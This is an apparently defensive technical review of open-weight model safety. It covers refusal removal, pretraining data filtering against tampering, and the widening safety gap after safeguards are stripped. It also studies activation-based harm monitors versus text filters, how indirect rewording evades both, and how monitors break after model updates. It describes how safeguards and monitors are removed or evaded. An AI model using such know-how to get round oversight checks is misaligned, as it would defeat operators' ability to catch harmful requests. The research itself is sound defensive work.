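Refusal is easy to undo because the model can already write the answer. The attacker only has to change whether it refuses, which depends largely on one direction in the model's activations. Restoring a body of technical knowledge is harder because the attacker has to supply thousands of facts and the connections between them. That takes the right texts, enough expertise to choose them, and a training run long enough for the model to learn from them. An attacker who already has all of this also has less use for the model.

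Unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a model after training, has worked badly. It tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues note that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even unlearning methods designed to resist tampering last only several hundred steps when outside teams attack them.

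O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore filtered the data before training began, aiming for a model that knew little about biological threats. Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list. A small classifier then selects which flagged documents to discard. Most documents never reach the classifier, so filtering uses less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The strongest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data, which inevitably included a lot of harmless biology.

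In one study, researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full dataset and the others on filtered versions of it. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on biology questions that could be relevant to weapons, and they scored no better than chance when the test didn't show the answer options side by side. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

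The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the topic. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier defences had withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the rival defences. This may be the most useful result for a hospital that plans to fine-tune its model.

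The ten-thousand-step run took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors, which is within reach of a small company or a determined individual. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about this research, Casper calls the result a proof of concept.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that filtering a model's training data may provide little or no resistance to tampering. Two sets of weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds when trained further. Working with the *Deep Ignorance* models, the researchers used little compute to rearrange the filtered model's weights without changing its answers. After 293 training updates, it scored 69.3% on the questions it was training on, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the rearrangement, it had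 reached 58.5%. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. On questions kept out of the training, the unfiltered model scored 60%, the filtered model 45.3%, and the rearranged filtered model 54%. Rearranging the filtered model closed more than half the gap, and with only three repeats the remaining difference is uncertain. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. The paper does show that slow relearning is poor proof that knowledge is absent, since a developer could slow relearning without removing any knowledge. Future tests of filtering will have to include this kind of attack.

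Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. This matters because many self-hosted systems search documents or the web before replying. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics, made the models fail even when they were given the passage. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers add that someone who can already find the right passage gains less from a model's help with it.

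Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering training data has a lasting effect when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes toxic language or examples of compliance with harmful requests. Filtering also works poorly for niche scientific topics. They mention one attempt that was ineffective for gpt-oss, which suggests that the results depend on how the filtering is done. Computer security is even harder to filter, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

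A hospital can't apply data filtering itself, because the developer has already finished the expensive part of training by the time the hospital downloads the model. It can only choose a model whose developer filtered the data, and few developers publish enough detail about their filtering to allow a comparison.

### The gap grows with model size

How much this matters depends on what a model can do once its refusals are gone. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this for models that are now old: Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion.

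They needed a way to measure dangerous ability without publishing dangerous answers, so they combined two safer tests. One measured how often a model complied with requests about weapons or cyberattacks. The other used multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but draw on related knowledge. The estimate multiplies the results:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

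The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons. After the team removed the safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%. Removing them barely changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Multiplying these accuracies by 95% compliance gives estimated scores of 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards intact and compliance at 5%, even the largest model would score only 0.04. The researchers call the difference between the scores with and without safeguards the safety gap, and it widened with model size in both families.

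If anything, size matters more than the formula implies. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The smallest model's score is 40% of the way from 25% to 100%, and the largest model's is 80% of the way.

The estimate is rough. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work, and a model that knows the facts may still give poor instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two model families. Their hardware could not run refusal removal on the 405-billion-parameter model, so the result for that model comes from retraining alone.

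The method an attacker uses to remove the safeguards affects the quality of the resulting model. Retraining lowered the quality of Llama's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal removal was cheaper and left quality almost unchanged.

With safeguards in place, the estimated danger stayed low and nearly flat as the models grew, because larger models had more knowledge but still refused harmful requests. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that complied unusually often from the start. A developer who tests only the intact model before release could therefore conclude that a new, larger version is no more dangerous than the last, and badly underestimate what people can do within a week by removing its safeguards.

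## Experiments on what internal monitors detect

An internal monitor can keep running after someone edits a model to stop it from refusing requests. It is most useful if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer and a text filter would miss.

The case for internal monitors is that a model's activations may show that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. They used this finding to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which compares a new request's activations with the average activations for harmful and for harmless requests. Later experiments also support the separation of the two signals, but they give much less support to the idea that the harm signal detects harmful requests better than the model's own refusals do.

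### Harm readings and refusal readings

A harm reading reflects what a request asks for, while a refusal reading reflects whether the model is about to refuse. The two nearly always agree on plainly worded requests, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful ones. If a harmful request is reworded so that the model no longer refuses it, the refusal reading falls, but the harm reading could stay high, allowing the operator to detect the request.

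Mishra and colleagues looked for each signal at the end of the request and just before the reply. In one example, Latent Guard raised false alarms at different points for two models given the same harmless request, which asked for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard raised its false alarm just before the reply.

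To test this on a larger scale, they used requests on which two models disagreed. Suppose models A and B each have a monitor, and consider only the requests that exactly one of the models refused. If both monitors respond to the text alone, they rank these requests the same way. One monitor's success at predicting its own model's refusals is then the other's failure, so an AUROC of 0.7 for A means 0.3 for B. If each monitor follows its own model's decision, both AUROCs can be well above 0.5. The researchers add the two and subtract 1:

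disagreement score = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

With 0.7 and 0.3 the score is 0. With 0.7 and 0.75 it is 0.45, close to the 0.49 obtained by measuring how likely each model was to begin its reply with a refusal. Latent Guard scored 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 a few tokens later, just before the reply. The same monitor, trained on the same 200 examples, therefore measures mostly harm at the first position and mostly refusal at the second. The test would miss a tendency to refuse that all the models share, because that would also score 0.

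*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a possible reason for the separation. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, swapping activations between matched pairs of requests showed that refusal depended on a narrow harm signal, while the model's answers to moral questions depended on much broader moral information. The full causal test covered only this model and 42 pairs. A simpler version of the test suggested that refusal in a Llama model also depends on the broader information, so the result may not generalise.

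### Fifteen models and 2,248 reworded requests

Mishra and colleagues tested 38 monitors on 15 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The monitors differed in method, training data and where they read the activations. On held-out requests from familiar sources, the internal monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998, and even a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 0.96 to 0.98. A near-perfect score on such data therefore helps very little in choosing a monitor.

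The harder test used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious. The typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The table compares detection rates when each monitor is set to flag harmless requests as often as the model refuses them.

| Detector | What it reads | Harmful requests caught |
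|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the request | 22.5% |
| Linear probe | Activations at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard | Activations just before the reply | 43.9% |

The sentence-embedding classifier uses a small, separate language model to turn the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It learned from the same 4,000 examples as the linear probe and performed about equally well. So at the end of the request, probing a model of up to 32 billion parameters revealed little beyond what a much smaller model could extract from the text.

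The linear probe clearly outperformed the sentence-embedding classifier only on persuasively framed requests, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. This advantage held in all 15 models, but the probe lost it when trained on only a few hundred examples.

Reading just before the reply seems better, at 43.9%, but the monitors that beat the model's refusals were exactly those that followed the refusal decision. Every monitor with a disagreement score of at least 0.25 caught 4 to 10 percentage points more than the refusals did. Those with scores of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points, and no monitor scored between 0.18 and 0.25.

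### Where the extra detections come from

A monitor that reads the refusal decision can still beat the refusals themselves. A reply either is a refusal or isn't, whereas the monitor's score also shows how close the model came to refusing. The arithmetic makes clear where any improvement must come from. Let p be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, a the share of those that the monitor flags, and b the share that it flags among the harmful requests the model answers. Compared with the refusals, the monitor loses the refused requests it misses and gains the answered ones it catches:

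gain = −p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and p = 0.32, it refuses 320 and answers 680. A monitor that catches 440 in total has a gain of 0.12. If the monitor flags 90% of the refused requests, it misses 32 of them, so it must flag 152 of the answered requests (the 120 extra plus 32 to replace those it missed), which makes b about 0.22.

The 0.9 is an example value. Mishra and colleagues measured medians of 0.94 for a and 0.18 for b, which give a gain of about 10 percentage points. When they calculated the gain for each model separately, the median was 7 points, because a gain calculated from medians can differ from the median gain. The monitor did better than the refusals in 12 models and worse in none.

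All of the gain comes from requests that count as answered, so it depends heavily on how "answered" is defined. The researchers counted a reply as an answer unless it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. Another language model reviewed 135 such "answers" to harmful requests and classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in words that weren't on the list. Much of the monitor's apparent gain may therefore be over this crude method of detecting refusals rather than over the refusals themselves.

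That audit sampled answers in general, not specifically the ones the monitor flagged. The researchers also read the openings of twelve flagged replies. Three or four complied outright, about half hedged or toned down the request, and two were refusals. So the monitor catches some real failures, but nobody has counted them properly.

Training on more examples gave further evidence that the monitors just before the reply detect a refusal decision. With 100 examples of each class, the linear probe there did 8 points better than the refusals, but with 2,000 it did 2.5 points worse. More labelled examples of harm should have helped a probe that was learning to recognise harm. The extra examples apparently made this probe rely less on the refusal signal that had made it useful.

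Mishra and colleagues treat the monitor as a replacement for the model's refusals. This is a fair way to compare two detectors, but an operator such as a hospital would run both. The share caught by at least one is p + (1 − p)b, or about 44% with the measured medians. The combined false-alarm rate would be between 4.5% and 9%, depending on how often their false alarms overlap. For a hospital with an intact model, the relevant figures are b and the added false alarms.

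One result is more encouraging for hospitals, where harmless questions often sound alarming. The researchers also set the thresholds using only harmless requests with violent or criminal-sounding words. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class then caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model's own refusals did, while the best text classifier trained on the same examples caught 3 points more. But the probes also raised many more false alarms on harmless requests that imitate the style of known attacks. The linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of these, while the model refused 4%. Hospital staff rarely write that way, so this tradeoff could suit a hospital better than a public chatbot.

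### A blind spot shared with text filters

Karne avoided the weak definition of an answer by having judges read several replies to each request. The main target was Gemma-4-31B. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, all seven monitors caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. On the most indirect wordings, the ratio of the first share to the second (a/b in the notation above) ranged from 1.1 to 6.4, and it was about 3 for the three internal monitors. Mishra and colleagues' medians give a ratio of about 5.

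Karne's explanation is that both the model and its guards treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. The harm reading in Gemma's activations fell when a request became less explicit but kept the same aim. It fell by an average of 2.4 standard deviations, measured on ordinary chat messages, for 284 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded directly but answered when they were worded indirectly. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was 2.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary messages. A monitor using this reading missed most of the answered requests because they typically scored between 1.2 and 1.5.

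The same thing happened inside Qwen3Guard, a text filter that is itself a language model. Karne shifted its activations in the direction that separates blunt wordings from indirect ones, without changing the text. The filter had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, and after the shift it flagged all of them. A direction computed entirely from harmless messages raised the figure to 96%, so bluntness alone can apparently trigger the filter.

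Two guards may not reliably cover each other's mistakes, because monitors often miss the same requests. Karne tested 21 pairs of monitors, and 15 of them missed requests together more often than independent monitors would. In another test, Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of these, while all seven monitors together missed 184 at the same overall false-alarm rate of 1%. The combination did worse because each monitor needed a stricter threshold to stay within the shared limit, and their mistakes overlapped too much for the extra monitors to make up for it.

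Karne improved Qwen3Guard's detection by fine-tuning it on blunt, direct and indirect versions of both harmful and harmless requests, so that wording no longer predicted the label. On new requests, its detection rate for harmful ones that the model would answer rose from 24% to 89%. False alarms rose only from 0.6% to 1.1% on indirectly worded harmless messages, but from 0.4% to 9.4% on harmless questions containing violent words. Karne did not try this on an internal monitor. If activations also mostly reflect wording, similar training data might help there, but a probe can detect harmfulness only if the activations encode it.

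### Why *Beyond Linear Probes* looks more favourable

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results. It adds products of activations to the linear probe, so the monitor can respond to combinations of activations that mean little separately. The monitor calculates these extra terms in stages, and only when the simpler stages give an uncertain result. Most requests are easy, so the average computation stays close to that of a linear probe.

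They score their monitors with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

On WildGuardMix, a large public collection that includes many adversarial prompts, the probes had F1 scores between 83% and 89% across four models. For comparison, a monitor with a precision of 95% and a detection rate of 80% has an F1 of about 87%. The more complex probes barely improved on the plain linear ones, scoring 88.9% compared with 88.0% on Gemma-3-27B.

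These results are compatible with the less favourable studies because the experiments measured something different. Oldfield and colleagues compared probes mainly with other probes and did not test whether the model would have refused the same prompts. They reported F1, which is not calculated at a fixed false-alarm rate that a busy service could accept. They also trained on tens of thousands of prompts from the same collection as the test set. Even so, F1 for Gemma fell from about 98% on held-out training data to 89% on the official test set.

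Their own tests on other datasets show how much a probe's accuracy depends on the data. On real messages to a public chatbot, one of the Gemma probes caught 79% of the toxic messages but also flagged 12.5% of the acceptable ones. Because only about 7% of the messages were toxic, two out of three flags were wrong. A hospital that copied this probe and its threshold would also get mostly false flags, and probably an even higher share of them if harmful requests were rarer there.

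Two of the four models were base models, which are not trained as chat assistants. Their probes scored about 84% to 86%, not far below the other two. Base models have no safety training to produce a refusal signal, so the probes must have been using something else. This is a reason to expect that probes can still detect some harm after an operator or redistributor removes a model's refusals.

### After refusal removal

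*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) studied four model families, each in three versions: the base model, the safety-trained model and a copy of the safety-trained model with its refusals removed. All twelve models were small, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

Llorente-Saguer trained probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and tested them partly on datasets not used in training. The average AUROC was 0.982, and the probes caught about 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Removing a model's refusals changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, and a probe trained on the safety-trained model lost almost no AUROC on the edited copy. This is useful for a hospital that switches to a redistributor's copy of its model, although other changes to a model can degrade a probe much more. Llorente-Saguer's earlier paper, *The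 Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), reported the same result in two of these model families with a detector trained only on harmless prompts. Removing refusals changed the detector's AUROC from 0.950 to 0.952 in one family and from 0.942 to 0.937 in the other.

Some evidence also suggests that broader abilities survive. When Reblitz-Richardson suppressed OLMo-3's refusal direction, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's accuracy on moral judgments stayed within two percentage points. This was a mild intervention, since the refusal rate was low to begin with.

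The surviving probes read the tokens of the request, whereas probes that read just before the reply rely on a different direction, about 73 degrees away in Llorente-Saguer's safety-trained models. When Llorente-Saguer deleted the refusal direction from the recorded activations and trained new probes, those reading the request lost at most 0.01 in AUROC when the request had no chat formatting. Those reading just before the reply lost between 0.19 and 0.40. In the worst case, AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.601.

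So refusal removal probably does the most damage to the monitors that performed best on intact models. None of these studies tested Mishra and colleagues' strongest monitors on edited models, but a monitor that relies on the model's refusal decision has little signal to use once that decision is gone. A probe that reads the request is a better choice for an operator who worries about receiving an edited model, even if it scores slightly worse on the original.

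Once the refusals are gone, p in the gain formula is 0, so the gain equals the probe's detection rate. A probe that only matches an intact model's refusals can therefore become the main protection on an edited copy.

How much it would catch in practice is uncertain. Llorente-Saguer used clean, single English prompts, mostly plain statements of a harmful aim, which are easy for nearly every detector. No one has repeated the comparison on edited models using the kind of rewording that cut detection to about a third in Mishra and colleagues' tests. The largest models in a follow-up had 9 billion parameters.

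Text filters never read the model's activations, so editing those activations doesn't affect them, and surviving such edits also gives the probe no advantage over them. On the same prompts, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% and WildGuard caught 99.6%, but ShieldGemma caught only 30%. The probe's main advantage is that it adds only about 4 milliseconds to a run of the model.

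### Readings taken during the reply

A monitor can also keep checking activations while the model writes. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before the reply with activations averaged over its first 32 tokens, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Successful attacks weakened the harm signal, the refusal signal or both before the reply began. Once the model started writing harmful text, the harm signal returned, strongly for two of the three kinds of attack tested and moderately for the third.

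This suggests that monitors that stop at the start of the reply miss useful information. But Chua and colleagues did not build a monitor, choose a threshold or count false alarms. By that stage an output filter could also detect the harmful text, so the proper comparison is with a filter that is given the same 32 tokens.

The researchers used the finding to improve safety training instead. Their method trains the model so that harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests, before and during the reply. Average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its original level on both models, and mistaken refusals did not increase.

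If someone removed the refusals from a self-hosted model trained this way, they might also remove much of the harm reading. Harm readings seem to survive refusal removal because the harm and refusal directions are far apart, but this method deliberately brings them closer together. Chua and colleagues considered only attackers who send text, so this possibility remains untested.

### Stopping a reply or steering it

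An operator whose internal monitor detects harm can use that signal to block replies or to steer the model towards refusing. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) compared these two uses in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, under an attack that cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%.

The monitor flagged every attacked prompt and none of the harmless everyday instructions. Because this attack leaves the activations that the monitor reads unchanged, this result shows only that the monitor can tell plainly harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Kwon notes that the attack would not affect a text filter on the request either. The monitor wrongly flagged 12% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and it gave much lower scores to harmful prompts from a different collection. Adding more varied harmful examples to its training raised those scores, but it also raised the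 false-alarm rate on the dangerous-sounding prompts to 64%.

Steering did much worse. At the best setting, the model refused 83% of the attacked harmful prompts but also 40% of the harmless ones. If a service received 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, steering at that setting would refuse about 8 of the harmful requests and 396 of the 990 harmless ones.

Both methods use the same direction but affect harmless requests differently. A monitor measures where a request falls along the direction and leaves the request unchanged if the score is low. Steering moves every request along the direction, so the later layers process some harmless ones as harmful.

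Steering did less damage when Kwon changed only the reply's activations. The model then refused 48% of harmful prompts and 12% of harmless ones. A better version used the whole difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it complies, instead of a single harm direction. It restored refusals on about 75% of harmful prompts, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 12% to 18%. It also worked on harmful prompts in a second model, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

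Steering can therefore be fairly selective, but even the best version let through a quarter of the prompts that the monitor caught. An operator could also steer only the requests that a monitor flags, so the harm would be limited to requests flagged by mistake. The user would then get an ordinary refusal instead of a reply that breaks off. However, simply stopping the reply is easier and doesn't depend on how the model responds to steering.

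## Tests of internal monitors after model and software updates

An internal monitor is fitted to the exact version of the model it was trained on. Suppose the hospital trains a linear probe in January, fine-tunes its model on discharge letters in March, compresses the weights in June to fit a cheaper graphics card, and moves to a newer release in September. The probe still scores every request, but its scores may no longer be reliable.

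Two models can hold the same information in different activations, but a probe's weights stay fixed. If a replacement for the toy model swapped the first two activations, the request for a fake bank email would produce (0, 3, 1) instead of (3, 0, 1). The probe with weights (2, −1, 2) would score the request −5.5 instead of 3.5 and fail to flag it.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer. On trivia tasks, the moved probes did no better than guessing. On questions about whether the model's own replies were safe, their average AUROC was 0.64. Successive versions of one model usually have much more in common, so a probe is more likely to keep working after an update than after a move to an unrelated model.

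### Lost ranking and a misplaced threshold

An update can stop a monitor from ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. It can also leave the ranking intact but shift the scores, so the old threshold is in the wrong place. The table shows the second failure, using the seven requests from the earlier example and a threshold of 2.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
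|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.5, 2.5, −0.5 | 1, −1.5, −2, −3 | 67% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Every score 1 lower | 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 | 0, −2.5, −3, −4 | 33% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Every score 1.5 higher | 5, 4, 1 | 2.5, 0, −0.5, −1.5 | 67% | 25% | 0.92 |

AUROC depends only on which request in each pair scores higher, so shifting every score by the same amount can't change it. Moving the threshold by that amount would restore the original results.

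If an update adds the same list of numbers d to the activations of every request, each score changes by w·d. With w = (2, −1, 2), adding (0, 0, −0.5) lowers every score by 1. Adding (1, 2, 0) moves the activations much further but leaves the scores unchanged, because the effects cancel. The size of a change in the activations is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the scores.

### Ranking after fine-tuning and compression

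Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, including detecting harmful requests and detecting personal information. Duan then changed the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Five changes compressed the model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and seven fine-tuned it. Duan measured how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

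After compression, AUROC fell that far in only 1.9% of 840 tests and never dropped below 0.70. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and about one test in seven ended below 0.70. Fine-tuning a model that was already compressed did the most damage. Fine-tuning on the hospital's discharge letters is therefore a bigger threat to its probe than compressing the model to run on the cheaper graphics card, although compression may do more harm on small models. Bakker and Louizos found that 4-bit compression lowered an ordinary probe's AUROC by 0.036 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.002 on the 7-billion-parameter version.

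The damage also varied by task. Probes that detect personal information, which a hospital might well want, had large drops in performance in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for probes that detect harmful requests. Some of the fine-tuning retrained how the model handles personal information, which may have raised the 57% figure.

The updated models usually still contained the information needed for detection. New probes that Duan trained on these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

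*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found less damage after much heavier retraining. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Changes in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053 across two test sets, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

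A 35-degree rotation still leaves 82% of the separation along the old direction, because the share that remains is the cosine of the angle. The reasoning models kept 88% to 98%, more than expected from the rotation alone.

Duan pooled results from six fixed layers and read a single token, while Tsatsos chose the best layers and averaged over the last eight tokens. These choices may partly explain why their results differ, but neither Duan nor Tsatsos tested this. Tsatsos also judged the probes mainly by AUROC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and that many false alarms would be a nuisance in a hospital.

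### The old threshold on a new release

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on public models of up to 9 billion parameters and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to updated versions of the models. In 18 tests covering 16 updates, they counted a failure when the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

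By that standard, 11 of the 18 tests failed, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Every probe would have met Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
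| Qwen2 7B chat to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. A hospital that receives 1,000 harmless questions a day would go from about 10 false alarms a day to about 151. In the second row, the monitor raised fewer alarms and missed most harmful prompts.

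The first row is the least realistic for a hospital. Eight of the 11 failures came from updates that began with a base model, where the researchers gave the chat versions text without the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message. The other four rows cover switches between released chat models, like the hospital's September upgrade. Two of those four failed, and in the Llama case the default formatting changed along with the weights. The sample is small and the models are now old, but the failures show that a threshold may not carry over after an update.

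A uniform shift in the scores, as in the toy example, accounts for much of the change in the false-alarm rate. In tests on the second group of updates, it reproduced that change to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of cases. Allowing the spread of the scores to change too raised this to 90.5%.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves. Training it on safety data caused five to seven times as much threshold error as training it on general instructions, apparently because safety training moved harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. The error was largest after the shortest run, which lasted 25 steps. An operator who gives a model a little extra safety training could therefore miscalibrate the monitor without noticing.

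### Numerical precision and serving software

Activations can change even when the weights don't. A serving engine processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, the order can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

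Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with three batch sizes and three number formats, and measured how many individual verdicts changed between two runs on the same input. Comparing accuracy would have missed most of these changes, because accuracy stays the same when a probe gains one correct answer and loses another.

For probes that read the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. For probes that read the twentieth token of the reply, 2.8% changed, nearly all because the model had written something different. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that word. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size alone gave different twentieth tokens in 25% of cases. When the replies differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed,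 compared with 0.15% when they matched.

The changes were equally common in both directions and left AUROC almost unchanged, so neither kind of failure described above occurred. They matter more for an audit, because rerunning a logged request may produce a different reply and a different verdict. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size changed no verdicts.

One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in float16 (another 16-bit format), failed outright because the model produced activations too large for the format to hold. The values became invalid in every layer tested except an early one. An operator would notice, because the model's output becomes useless too.

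Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, not harmful requests, and the batches contained at most 16 inputs. A safety monitor with a strict threshold on a busy server could be more sensitive.

### Repairs and the data they need

Resetting the threshold is the easiest repair. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and picks a threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in the nine tests where they tried this. The reset does not restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before.

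The stored prompts should resemble the hospital's real questions. Using live traffic instead is risky because its share of harmful requests can change. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, a repair based on live traffic reduced detection to between 21% and 32%.

If the probe's ranking itself has worsened, the operator can try realignment, which means running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a formula that converts new activations into their old equivalents. The operator then runs the original probe on the converted activations. Duan used this method to repair all 111 damaged probes in a set of 216, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half its lost AUROC. That standard is lenient, but the harmfulness probes returned to about 0.95, their original level. Realignment requires the old model or its saved activations on those prompts.

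Realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two versions of it on 27 updates and tests. One left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the other did so in 13. An operator who realigns a probe should check the threshold afterwards.

Bakker and Louizos propose a probe that depends less on individual activations. The probe represents each request by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. A question about overdoses may lie close to the same anchors in two models whose individual activations differ. The operator can move the probe to a new model just by running the anchors through that model, without labelling anything.

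Fine-tuning had little effect on these probes. On Qwen2.5-7B they lost 0.001 to 0.012 of AUROC, compared with 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes. They lost more when moved among six models, where their average AUROC for detecting unsafe replies fell from 0.95 to 0.86 on one set of prompts and from 0.88 to 0.84 on another. On gpt-oss-20b it was only 0.58 and 0.67, although the 0.58 is very uncertain because newer models gave few unsafe replies to the first set of prompts. A hospital switching to gpt-oss would do better to label new examples and train a new probe.

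### What an update does to an external filter

An external filter reads only text, so an operator who updates the model can keep the filter's threshold for requests, but the model's replies may change. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed the cache that stores a model's intermediate results during a conversation. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%.

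Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100, and a filter misses 20% of the harmful replies. Then 20 replies get through. If the model loses 15.2% of its refusals, it answers about 237 requests and about 47 replies get through, even though the filter still misses only 20%. The filter may also miss a larger share if the new replies differ in style from those it learned to recognise.

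### How an operator would notice

A misplaced threshold produces no error message. Staff will complain if false alarms rise fifteenfold, but a lack of alarms looks like good news. The probe's confidence is not a reliable warning either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues added small simulated changes to a safety classifier's inputs. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but its average confidence fell by only 14%. Tsatsos's results suggest that real updates are usually less disruptive than this simulation.

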